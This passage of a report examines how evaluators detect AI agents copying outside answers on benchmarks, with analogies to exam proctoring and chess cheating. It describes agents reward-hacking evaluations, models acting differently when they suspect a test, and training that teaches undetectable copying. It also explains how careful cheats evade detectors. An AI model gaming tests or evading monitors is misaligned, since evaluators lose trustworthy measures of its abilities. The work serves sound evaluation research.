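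### Why ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring

ProctorU, a large proctoring company, announced in May 2021 that it would stop selling proctoring that relied on AI alone. According to Higher Ed Dive, it made the change because schools weren't consistently reviewing the flagged sessions, and because the software created more chances to accuse students unfairly and increased instructors' workload.

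Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* reports that schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions in the company's data, and that an audit at the University of Iowa found a similar 14%. If nobody reviews a flag, the school either ignores possible cheating or punishes a student based on the flag alone.

Many flags had trivial causes. The software flagged students for rubbing their eyes, and Occupational Health & Safety's *ProctorU Gets Rid of AI-Only Proctoring* (2021) gives the example of a barking dog, which the software might record as unusual background noise. ProctorU kept the AI flags but included review by a trained proctor and a second person in the service. It had a commercial interest in recommending human proctors because it sold their services, but its low review rates are still a warning to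 evaluators who plan to have people check every flag.

### Deterrence and higher unproctored scores

Proctoring may prevent cheating even if it rarely detects any. Most of the students in the Twente trial believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, although it had just failed to catch six of them cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare Proctorio to a placebo, which works because people believe in it.

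Scores tend to be higher without proctoring. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, summarise several comparisons. In one, Dendir and Maxwell found that average scores in two online courses with 648 students were 18.6 and 13.5 percentage points lower after webcam proctoring was introduced. Steger and colleagues combined 49 studies of ability tests and found a much smaller average advantage for unproctored test takers, 0.2 standard deviations. The advantage was mostly on questions whose answers are easy to look up. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, which covers more recent work, found lower scores under proctoring in nine of 14 studies.

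These gaps may have causes other than cheating. Being filmed makes some people anxious, and some avoid proctored tests. In an experiment that Bergmans and colleagues describe, 30% of participants withdrew from the proctored version and 19% from the unproctored one, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a webcam deters cheating as well as a person in the room. Vazquez and colleagues, also cited in the Twente paper, studied 974 economics students. Unsupervised students scored 11% to 15% higher than those with a live proctor, but only 1% to 5% higher than those with a web-based one. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*, however, found no significant difference between remote proctoring and direct supervision on a Dutch medical test. It attributes the effect of remote proctoring to deterrence, which may fade as students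 learn to get around the software.

Even a very large gap between unsupervised and supervised scores can't show which students cheated. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave 86 students a take-home midterm, and they averaged 96 out of 100. When he announced a supervised final, 27 of them dropped the course or skipped the exam. The remaining 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final, and Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission.

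Topaz and Bahl found a correlation of 0.06 between students' midterm and final scores. If exam nerves or a harder final had caused the drop in scores, good students should still have done better than weak ones, and the correlation should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7. AI-written midterm answers could explain the low correlation, but so could a final that tested very different material. The scores alone don't show which happened or who cheated. The exam papers contained more specific evidence, because many gave the same convoluted proof of one result, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the questions.

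### ACCA and the LSAT return to exam centres

Two large testing bodies gave up most remote exams in 2026. ACCA, a global association of accountants, has held its scheduled exams in centres since March, except in countries where it has no centre. It stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025. ACCA cited concern about security as technology evolves. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said safeguards could no longer keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those using AI. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA described this as a "tipping point".

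The Law School Admission Council announced in February that the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, would move to test centres for almost everyone from August. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* gives security as the main reason, along with fewer technical problems for test takers. The council confirmed the plan in May, in Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. The plan exempts people with some medical needs and those who live more than 180 miles from a centre. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to cheating in mainland China the year before.

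Remote candidates made up about 40% of LSAT takers but accounted for most score holds, which are results the council delays for security reasons. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to have a score held as one in a test centre. Remote candidates may have cheated more, or webcams may have produced more ambiguous evidence. Neither organisation's announcement includes figures on how many cheats remote proctoring missed or how many honest people it implicated. Krinsky warns that test centres are "not a panacea".

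### What carries over to agents

An evaluator can watch an agent much more closely than a proctor can watch a student. The agent works entirely on a machine that the evaluator controls, so the evaluator can record its whole screen and every command. The evaluator can't see searches on the developer's servers or answers in the model's memory. Recording an agent raises few privacy concerns because it doesn't involve filming a home or family. However, developers keep some things private, including some of their models' written reasoning.

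Agents have no direct counterpart to gaze, nerves or background noise. Deterrence might still work on them, since Ghosh found that a sentence announcing a recording made Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheat less.

An agent also has no career to lose, and the evaluator can repeat a doubtful run, whereas Dartmouth couldn't rerun an exam from months before. But a public report that a model cheated could damage its developer's reputation. Before publishing such a report, an evaluator should give the developer the complete log behind the accusation, which Dartmouth's students said they lacked in their own cases.

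An evaluator can easily copy Duolingo's experiment by attaching invented alerts to runs known to be honest, mixing them with real alerts, and counting how many of the invented ones reviewers uphold.

Detectors may also flag some developers' agents more than others for reasons unrelated to cheating. Suppose one agent's search tool loads ten pages in advance and another's loads only the page the model chooses. The first agent will load far more pages whose addresses the detector treats as suspicious, even if neither agent copies anything. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the two agents' false-positive rates on fresh tasks, where every flag for an outside answer is false.

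## Choosing a threshold and checking a flagged run

Most detectors give each run a score, and the evaluator must choose the score at which a run counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more copied answers but also flags more honest runs. The share of flags that are correct depends on how often the detector misses copying, how often it flags honest runs, and how common copying is.

### From error rates to precision

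Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N runs, the detector correctly flags N × π × r and wrongly flags N × (1 − π) × f. N cancels out, so

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

At a base rate of 1%, ten of 1,000 runs used an outside answer. A detector with a recall of 83%, the figure Wang and colleagues measured for their answer-page judge, flags 8.3 of those ten on average. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9.9 of the other 990 runs, and precision is 8.3 ÷ 18.2, or 46%. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, it flags about one of the other runs, and precision rises to 89%.

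| Base rate | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 89% |
| 0.4% | 25% | 77% |

The bottom row matches Hamin and Edelman's finding that o3 passed 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by looking up newer code.

Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that network intrusion detectors need a very low false-positive rate because intrusions are rare. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1%, and only a rare exception reached 0.1%.

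AI transcript reviewers can be much less accurate. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested reviewers on 1,081 transcripts and checked 333 of them by hand. One reviewer looked for "ground truth access", which includes answers from outside sources, memorised answers and prompts that reveal too much. With GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, recall was 70%, the false-positive rate was 16% and precision was 39%. If only 1% of runs involved ground truth access, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%.

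### What a perfect validation score proves

Wang and colleagues' judge had perfect precision on Medbullets, but it raised at most ten flags there. A judge with a true precision of 74% would get ten out of ten flags right about one time in 20.

Perfect precision on a small set also doesn't mean that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false flags in n honest runs is (1 − f)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

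(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30. The table shows what the rule implies for a detector with 83% recall and a base rate of 1%.

| Honest runs checked, none flagged | Upper limit on false-positive rate | Precision at that limit |
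|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 46% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 89% |

At least 148 of the 160 labelled Medbullets questions had no answer page, and the judge flagged none of them. With a sample this small, its false-positive rate could still be about 2% per question. At that rate, only about 30% of its flags would be correct if the base rate were 1%.

The rule assumes that the honest runs are independent, and an evaluator learns much less from fifty attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of fifty tasks. It also assumes that the people checking the runs miss nothing. Mohl and colleagues allow for missed cases in a related calculation. To rule out a 5% rate of flawed transcripts, reviewers need about 60 clean transcripts if they catch every flaw and about 120 if they catch half.

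Fresh tasks are a good source of honest runs for this check. Dubois and colleagues point out that different models can respond differently to the same instructions, so the evaluator should repeat the check after changing the reviewer model.

After 300 honest runs without a false flag, the upper limit on the false-flag rate is 1%. A simple estimate, which treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, is 1 ÷ (n + 2) for n runs, or 0.33% here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper limit as a best estimate in later decisions can backfire. An evaluator who assumed a rate of 1% might set the threshold so high that many copied answers passed. The paper recommends using any relevant knowledge, which here might include the error rates of similar detectors. The upper limit is still the right figure for deciding what to claim publicly about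 the detector.

### Combining signals

Evaluators often have more than one sign of copying. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more common it is in runs with an outside answer than in honest runs. For a detector's flag, it is r ÷ f, so 83% recall and a 1% false-positive rate give a ratio of 83. The evaluator multiplies the odds by it:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio.

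A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 83 gives odds of 0.84 to 1, or a precision of 46%, as before.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to examine tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. To reach a precision of α, a detector needs

likelihood ratio ≥ (α ÷ (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) ÷ π).

At a 1% base rate, the true positive rate must be 99 times the false positive rate to reach 50% precision, and 891 times to reach 90%. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a score can't improve this ratio. For example, relabelling every score of 8 out of 10 as "95% likely" doesn't make the detector better at telling copied answers from honest work.

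Suppose that 60% of runs that copy an outside answer and 3% of honest runs contact the website that hosts the calendar library's newer release. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the probability of copying from 1% to 17%. If the run is also unusually short, and this is an independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability rises to 50%.

Two signs from the same log can be much weaker evidence together than multiplying their ratios suggests. Suppose the second sign is instead a burst of downloads from the same website, which also occurs in 60% of copied runs and 3% of honest ones. Multiplying the two signs' ratios of 20 gives a ratio of 400 and a probability of 80%. But a package installer can cause both signs at once without the agent looking for anything, much as open Canvas pages created log entries at Dartmouth. If the two signs occur together in 54% of copied runs and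 2.4% of honest ones, their joint ratio is only 22.5, and the probability is 19%.

The same thing happened with two AI reviewers that read the same transcripts. While developing their reviewers, Mohl and colleagues labelled 298 transcripts by hand and found ground truth access in 32.

| Reviewer | Flagged among the 32 | Flagged among the other 266 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 18 | 7.9 |
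| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 14 | 8.9 |
| Both | 12 | 4 | 25 |

The reviewers agreed on 16 flags, of which 12 (75%) were correct and four were false. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about one false flag. Multiplying their separate ratios assumes this independence and gives 70, which would make 89% of their shared flags correct.

*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnostic tests, measures this dependence by comparing how often two tests both clear a healthy subject with how often they would if they were independent. The two reviewers agreed in clearing 89.5% of the transcripts without ground truth access, compared with 88.3% expected under independence. They agreed on a false flag for 1.5% of these transcripts, compared with about 0.3% expected, so dependence accounts for most of their shared errors.

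Running the same reviewer again adds even less. Repeating a test gives near certainty only if the repeats are independent, as *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains. Two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other much more closely than GPT-5.4 agreed with Sonnet 4.6. In a customer service benchmark, GPT-5.4 mistook a simulated customer's ordinary replies for leaked answers, and a second run might well make the same mistake.

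### The cost of each error

Discarding a run in which the agent solved the task itself understates the agent's ability. On a leaderboard, this moves the developer down a few places. In a test of whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, it can make a dangerous model look safe. Accepting a copied answer overstates the agent's ability. A company might then buy an agent that can't fix its bugs, or a regulator might restrict a model that lacks the skill being tested.

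Let p be the probability that the run used an outside answer. Striking it out has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of losing an honest run, and passing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of accepting a copied one. Striking it out is the better choice when

p > cost of losing an honest run ÷ (cost of losing an honest run + cost of accepting a copied one).

The harm ratios in the next table are invented. For a public accusation, they compare the harm of a false accusation with the harm of failing to expose real copying.

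| Decision | Cost of wrongly acting : cost of wrongly not acting | Minimum probability | Ratio needed at 1% base rate | Ratio needed at 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a run from a leaderboard | 1 : 1 | 50% | 99 | 9 |
| Strike a run from a danger test | 10 : 1 | 91% | 990 | 90 |
| Publicly accuse a developer | 100 : 1 | 99% | 9,900 | 900 |

METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much these decisions can matter. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if detected cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If many of the detections were wrong, the lower figure would badly understate the model's ability. METR considered neither figure robust and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge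 that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

A detector's score alone can rarely justify a public accusation. With 83% recall and a 1% base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 12,000 to justify one, and the evaluator would need roughly 36,000 honest runs with no false flags to show that it was that low. An evaluator who screens many agents will also find some extreme scores by chance, as chess organisers do when they screen many players. Even a copied answer is weak evidence of whether the developer intended the copying.

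The threshold for having someone read a transcript can be much lower, because a false alarm wastes only that person's time. In Mohl and colleagues' main test, flagging a run when either AI reviewer objected gave 75% recall and 37% precision. Averaging the two reviewers' scores and rounding down raised precision to 64% but cut recall to 39%. The first rule is better for deciding which transcripts people should read.

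### How to review a flagged run

The reviewer starts with the submitted answer and works backwards to the first place where its distinctive part appears. That place may be a search snippet rather than a page the agent opened. In one SWE-bench Verified transcript from Mohl and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 displayed a later fix from the project's history at message 69 and wrote the same fix, including the explanatory comment, at message 86. In a CVE-Bench transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's built-in secret key without looking it up. The key first appeared in the model's own writing, so it probably came from memory, and the human grader recorded only a potential violation.

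Next, the reviewer checks what the agent had worked out before the answer appeared. In Wang and colleagues' MedMCQA runs, the agent's provisional answer was already correct in about a fifth of the steps where an answer page appeared. Agents also don't always use the answers they have. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents the solutions, the agents often still worked on the tasks in good faith, and some failed.

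The reviewer then reads the rules in the prompt saved with that run, since the evaluator may have changed them later. One task in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels from the plotting code without running the scripts, and human graders gave this their most serious rating. If the task had required only the labels, reading the code would have been much easier to defend.

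The evaluator then does several paired reruns. These test whether the agent needed the source and show what the agent writes without access to it.

Two people should judge the evidence separately and write down their verdicts before discussing them. As with the sampled transcripts, they should not know which runs the detector flagged. They also should not know what result the researcher expects, as Dubois and colleagues advise. Hiding the flags matters because proctors in Duolingo's first experiment upheld half of the invented alerts. Mohl and colleagues' human graders could see the AI reviewers' output when they labelled the main test set, which may have made the AI reviewers look more accurate than they were. If an AI model gives one of the verdicts, it should not be closely related to the model under review, because AI graders sometimes favour work by similar models.

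Finally, the developer should receive the full log and the draft finding, because it may recognise an automatic request or have search records that the evaluator lacks. But it shouldn't be able to veto the verdict. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. They had informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A written agreement that limits the developer to correcting facts and identifying confidential information would be better.

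### The leap-year line

Suppose a detector flags a run on the calendar task. By message 34, the agent has found the bug and written a repair that passes ten of the twelve tests. The repair fails the two leap-year tests because it assumes February always has 28 days. At message 41, the agent opens a forum page containing the accepted repair. At message 43, it changes one line and passes all twelve tests. The new line finds the last day of February by stepping back one day from 1 March, as the accepted repair does.

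The agent worked out most of the repair itself, so only that line is in doubt. The saved prompt banned later releases of the library but not discussions of the bug, so the agent broke no rule by opening the forum page.

When the evaluator reruns the task, the agent passes six of ten runs with the page blocked and nine of ten with it available. If the page made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the reruns don't show that the agent needed the page. But none of the six successful repairs made without the page steps back from 1 March.

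One reviewer concludes that the agent copied the line. The other thinks it could have written the line itself, since the failed tests showed the expected dates. The developer adds that the trick is well known and appears in documentation the agent was allowed to read. The objection is reasonable, but the agent had the same documentation and memory in the blocked runs and never used the trick.

Six repairs are a small sample. The chance of the agent writing this line unaided is 12.5% by the 1 ÷ (n + 2) estimate, with an exact upper limit of 39%. If an agent that used the page would write the line 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 7, or 2.3 at the upper limit. Because agents sometimes ignore solutions they have seen, the reviewers start with even odds that this one used the page. Finding the line raises that probability to 88%, or 70% at the upper limit.

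Under the thresholds above, the evaluator strikes the run from a leaderboard but keeps it as a pass in a danger test, where striking it required at least 91%. The agent also passed six of the ten blocked runs, which is another reason to keep the pass. The evidence falls well short of the 99% needed for a public accusation. The evaluator records that the agent probably took the last line from an outside answer, that it broke no rule, and that the reruns didn't establish whether it needed the help.

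## What happens when the cheat adapts to the detector

A detector's recall on known cases of careless copying poorly predicts how well it will catch anyone who tries to evade it.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of careless copying and 10% of careful copying. If 90 of the 100 known cases are careless, its measured recall is 86.5%. If only 10 of the next 100 cases are careless, the same detector's recall drops to 18.5%. At a base rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision falls from 47% to 16%. The evaluator may not notice, because the number of flags falls whether agents stop cheating or cheat more carefully.

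*Computer move?*, an analysis by the economics consultancy Oxera, makes the same point about chess. If most cheats consult an engine only for selected moves, most players with a z-score around 4.5 will be honest. The analysis also describes neural networks that researchers trained on 5,000 Lichess games. The networks detected cheating in only 52–57% of games outside their training data, barely better than guessing. The researchers had no record of which moves came from an engine, so they had to assume that banned players had cheated on every move.

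### Why a little engine help is hard to detect

Suppose a player matches the engine's first choice in 55% of positions without help and 95% with help, and gets help on a tenth of the moves. Over 250 positions, help on 25 moves adds an average of 10 matches (25 × 0.40). The standard deviation of an honest player's match count is 7.9, so the expected z-score is about 1.3. About one honest player in ten would score that high.

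For n positions and a share q of helped moves, the expected score is

z = 0.40 × q × √n ÷ √(0.55 × 0.45).

Because z grows with the square root of n, halving the share of helped moves quadruples the number of games needed to reach the same z. The table converts positions to games using an example in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, where nine games provide 200 relevant moves.

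| Share of moves helped | Positions for an expected z of 4 | Games for an expected z of 4 | Games for an expected z of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 619 | 28 | 44 |
| 10% | 2,475 | 111 | 174 |
| 5% | 9,900 | 446 | 696 |

A professional who plays 50 games a year and gets help on a tenth of moves would need more than two years to reach an expected score of 4. With help on a twentieth of moves, it would take about nine years. Even then, the chance of scoring 4 or more would be only about 50%. An online player can play that many games much faster.

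These figures are somewhat optimistic because moves within a game aren't independent. Regan's slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lower z-scores by 10–15% to allow for this, which raises the 2,475 positions to about 3,060–3,430. But help is easier to detect on moves the player would rarely find. If the player would have matched the engine on only 20% of the helped moves, the expected z over 250 positions would be 2.4, still just below the 2.50 that FIDE accepts as support for other evidence.

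Occasional help can still win games. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of a chess engine play each other at the strength of a modest club player, while a much stronger engine occasionally chose a move for White. Each average score comes from a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
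| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

By the usual rating formula, one well-timed move was worth about 140 rating points. The strong engine had to follow the whole game to choose the moment, so the result fits a player with an accomplice better than one who secretly checks a phone once. Keren has not yet tested the effect in games between people.

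### An agent that copies a few answers

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an agent honestly passes 60% of 500 tasks and copies the answers to ten that it would have failed. Its score rises to 62%, but its z-score is only 0.9. Given the earlier estimates of run-to-run variation, a paired rerun would need about nine rounds in each condition to detect the difference, and about 36 if the agent had copied five answers.

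Copying a few answers helps an agent less than a few engine moves help a chess player, because one move can decide a game, while one copied answer adds at most one pass. If the evaluator only wants a rough average over 500 tasks, copying too rare to detect statistically is usually too rare to matter. It matters much more when two agents on a leaderboard are a point apart, or when a single pass on a danger test would change a decision. In those cases, the evaluator should read the transcript and network log of every pass that could affect the result.

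### How chess and exam organisers responded

Chess organisers responded partly by making help harder to get. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Chess master crafts software to catch computer-assisted cheating* reports that FIDE guidelines introduced metal detectors and security cameras at tournaments. Online, the *Chess.com Official 2026 Event Rulebook* lets the site inspect a player's computer and room. Under its *Competitive Events Policy*, Chess.com can also ask for a second camera diagonally behind the player, pointing at the mouse hand.

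Players who broadcast their own games usually have to delay the video. *Proctor, Chess.com's Fair Play Software For Prize Events* lists delays of 10 to 20 seconds for most fast events and 60 seconds for some slower ones. A delay makes the broadcast less useful to an accomplice, but it doesn't stop a player from sending the position some other way.

The best evidence that any of this works comes from Chess.com's monitoring program, Proctor, which records the player through front and back cameras and shows staff which programs are running. In September 2025, Chess.com made Proctor compulsory in Titled Tuesday and other prize events. Korley's *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* reports that Chess.com then closed half as many titled players' accounts for cheating in prize events. Seven of the prize-event closures since June came from events that didn't use Proctor. Staff closed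 six accounts on video evidence, typically because someone else was playing or someone nearby was giving advice. They found one case of a player using an engine while Proctor was monitoring them, before the full rollout.

These are the company's own figures, without a control group, and they count only the cheats it caught. A player who got help with one move per game would probably not have stood out before or after the change. Some cheats may also have moved elsewhere. Chess.com closed more titled accounts for cheating in ordinary games, though Korley attributes this to reviewers having more time for those cases. Still, Proctor changed the kind of evidence available, and the six video cases needed no statistical analysis.

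Organisers have also moved important games to places they control. Oxera describes a shift towards face-to-face tournaments and physical searches, at some cost. According to *State Of Chess*, Chess.com's main online events now serve as qualifiers for the Esports World Cup, an in-person competition where a player who depended on help at home would have to do without it. But in-person events must keep adapting too. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Ruined Chess for Everyone* reported that a developer had combined Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses with an engine to suggest moves during a game.

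ACCA and the Law School Admission Council made a similar move when they returned most exams to test centres. Krinsky explains that the few people who still take the LSAT remotely face tighter security and a live human proctor. The council also planned to offer many more test-centre places than it had test takers in the same months of the previous year. It isn't yet clear whether the change reduced cheating.

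### Three pressures on agents

A model may copy answers because it is an easy way to finish the task, and make no attempt to hide it. Evaluators using logs and transcripts should catch such a model about as well as they caught similar models. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and concluded that training methods strongly affect the behaviour. But a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. Evaluators should therefore measure recall again for each new model, and bear in mind that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test.

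Training may have rewarded another model for copying that went undetected. That model will then tend to copy in ways the training checks missed, so the recall measured on earlier models will overestimate recall on this one. This can happen without any plan to deceive, although deliberate falsification also happens, as the false records in the OpenAI incident showed. Asking the model won't establish whether it copied, because self-reports are unreliable.

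Even if the model hides nothing, a developer who profits from a high score can choose which runs to submit, or keep changing the agent until a published detector stops flagging it. Engineers can do the latter without being dishonest, if they fix each flagged run and assume that the unflagged ones are fine. Evaluators can limit the problem by running the agent themselves and deciding in advance how many runs will count.

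### How training spoils a detector

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a developer lowers the reward for every flagged run, training encourages the agent both to avoid copying and to copy in ways the detector misses.

The next table applies this to the detector from the start of the section, which catches 95% of careless copying and 10% of careful copying. It assumes that only unflagged copying carries over to the next round of training.

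| Stage | Careless copies | Careful copies | Flagged copies | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 86.5 | 87% |
| After one round | 4.5 | 9 | 5.2 | 38% |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 12% |

In this example, training reduces copying by 92%, but flags fall by 99%, and the detector now finds only one copy in eight. Real training could turn out better if the model learns a general habit of not copying, or worse if it discovers new kinds of copying that the detector misses. Evaluators can't tell from the flag count which of these has happened.

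A developer can train against one detector and keep another for measurement. This works only if the two miss different things, and AI reviewers that read the same transcripts tend to share errors. The developer must also not use the second detector for smaller decisions, such as choosing between versions of a model. Repeatedly picking the version with the fewest flags slowly makes the detector less useful as a measure, just as training against it would.

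AISI suggests that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix than catching them, but warns that this may not be easy, since developers have known about the behaviour for more than a year. Anyone who tries it will need a measure of success that was not used in the training.

### Which defences still work

Fresh tasks are the strongest defence because they leave even a careful agent nothing to copy. However, writing them takes work, and the results are harder to compare with older ones. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions during the first test, so the evaluator should treat them as exposed afterwards.

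Records outside the agent's reach, such as the gateway log, are the next best defence, but they miss searches that run on somebody else's servers.

Using several detectors helps if they rely on different evidence. *Chess Signatures of Play* simulated two kinds of cheat. One took a little help on every move. The other played its best moves in the hardest positions and weaker ones elsewhere, so that its average accuracy and Regan's z-score exactly matched an honest player's. The table shows how often each detector would rate a cheat's game as more suspicious than an honest player's, where 50% is chance.

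| Simulated cheat | Overall accuracy and engine matches | Timing of good moves | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 100% | 59% | 99% |
| Best moves in the hardest positions | 49% | 95% | 94% |

The researchers designed these cheats to show the difference between the detectors, so the results don't predict how well a real cheat who knew about both detectors would do. Light help remained hard to detect. In simulated matches of 40 games, the timing test caught almost no cheats who had help on five or fewer of 40 moves per game, 79% of those with help on 12, and all of those with help on 20. Adding detectors can also increase false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1% of honest runs, and a flag from either counts, together they can flag up to 2%.

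The most direct way to measure how much careful cheating a detector catches is to have people try to beat it, as in the Twente trial. For agents, the testers should be independent of the people who built the detector, and should repeat the test when the model or the detector changes. If the detector catches all of 30 varied attempts, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers thought of. The evaluator can publish the number of attempts and misses without publishing the methods.

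### Secret and published detectors

Cheats can adjust their behavior to evade a published detector. When Regan's *Littlewood's Law* (2013) proposed a fixed threshold for z-scores, a reader warned that cheats would look for ways to stay just below it. Another reader suggested that a program could imitate a particular player at a slightly higher level, and Regan replied that an undeveloped part of his own model could do this.

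Publishing a detector's method also lets outsiders find mistakes. Oxera could go through Regan's method step by step, but left Chess.com's system out of its review because the details are proprietary. The z-score formula had to be public for *Chess Signatures of Play* to show that a cheat might leave the score unchanged. If a detector is secret, cheats may discover such a weakness before any independent researcher does. Secrecy also keeps accused players from examining the evidence, as in Chess.com's appeals.

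Under FIDE's online rules (2021), a result from a playing site's own secret detector is only an indication that requires further investigation, and FIDE must approve any software used officially.

Evaluators of agents could do much the same. They could use a secret detector to choose which runs people examine, but base any published finding on evidence that the developer can check, such as a logged download and the matching lines in the submission. They should publish the detector's false-positive rate and its results against people trying to beat it, and let an independent auditor inspect the parts that stay secret. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret rules before the runs start, so that in a later dispute the auditor can check that nobody changed the rules after seeing the results.

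Each flag reveals something about what triggers the detector, so its secret rules become less secret with use. A developer who can submit an agent a hundred times and see every verdict could learn a good deal about them. The evaluator can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions and by withholding the verdicts on individual runs until the evaluation is over. The evaluator will also have to replace the secret parts from time to time.

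## Scoring flagged runs and reporting the result

Once reviewers confirm that a run used an outside answer, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, drop the task, rerun it with the source removed, or publish a range of scores. These choices can lead to quite different results from the same evidence.

### One result scored four ways

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once each and passes 130. Reviewers confirm that ten of the passes used an outside answer. In five other runs, the agent looked for an outside answer but failed the task. When the evaluator blocks the source and reruns the ten tasks, the agent passes six.

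| Treatment of the ten runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 130 ÷ 200 | 65.0% |
| Count them as failures | 120 ÷ 200 | 60.0% |
| Drop the ten tasks | 120 ÷ 190 | 63.2% |
| Use the reruns | 126 ÷ 200 | 63.0% |
| Publish a range | lowest to highest | 60.0–65.0% |

Counting the runs as failures treats the agent as if it would have failed all ten tasks without help. The reruns suggest it would have solved at least one, so 60% probably understates its ability. But this option requires nothing beyond the review, and an agent gains nothing from any copying that the reviewers catch.

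An evaluator who drops the tasks assumes the agent would have passed them as often as it passed the rest. That is usually too generous, because agents often look for an answer after getting stuck, so the dropped tasks tend to be hard ones. The evaluator must also decide what to do with the five failed runs. Dropping their tasks too gives 120 ÷ 185, or 64.9%, almost the same as if nobody had checked for cheating. Under that rule, an agent could raise its score by getting caught cheating on every task it expected to fail.

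Dropping tasks can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a second agent honestly passes 124 of the 200 tasks, including eight of the ten disputed ones. If the first agent's copied runs count as failures, the second agent leads by 62% to 60%. If the evaluator drops the ten tasks for both agents, the second agent trails by 61.1% to 63.2%, because it loses eight passes that it earned.

A rerun shows what the agent can do without the source, but it also gives the agent a second attempt. Suppose an agent can solve a certain kind of task 60% of the time and copies the answer whenever it gets stuck. If the evaluator reruns only the 40% of tasks it copied, the agent solves 60% of those, which adds 24 percentage points and brings its score to 84%. Rerunning every task with the source blocked would avoid this bias but would require a second full evaluation. In the 200-task example, the reruns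 add only 3 points to the score obtained by counting copied answers as failures, so the bias is at most 3 points.

A range doesn't require any assumption about the ten runs, but readers may mistake it for a margin of error. The margin of error from chance alone is about 7 points either way for a score of 60% on 200 tasks. The range also leaves out any copying the detector missed. If the detector has a recall of 80% and ten cases were confirmed, it probably missed two or three more among the other passes, and the lower end should be just under 59%.

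The best option depends on what the score is for. On a leaderboard, counting copied runs as failures is simple and treats every developer alike. Reruns are better for estimating ability. In a danger test, the evaluator should publish the range and check whether the upper end would change the decision. The evaluator should write down the chosen rule before anyone sees the scores, since otherwise someone can pick the rule that puts a favoured agent ahead.

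### Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp score

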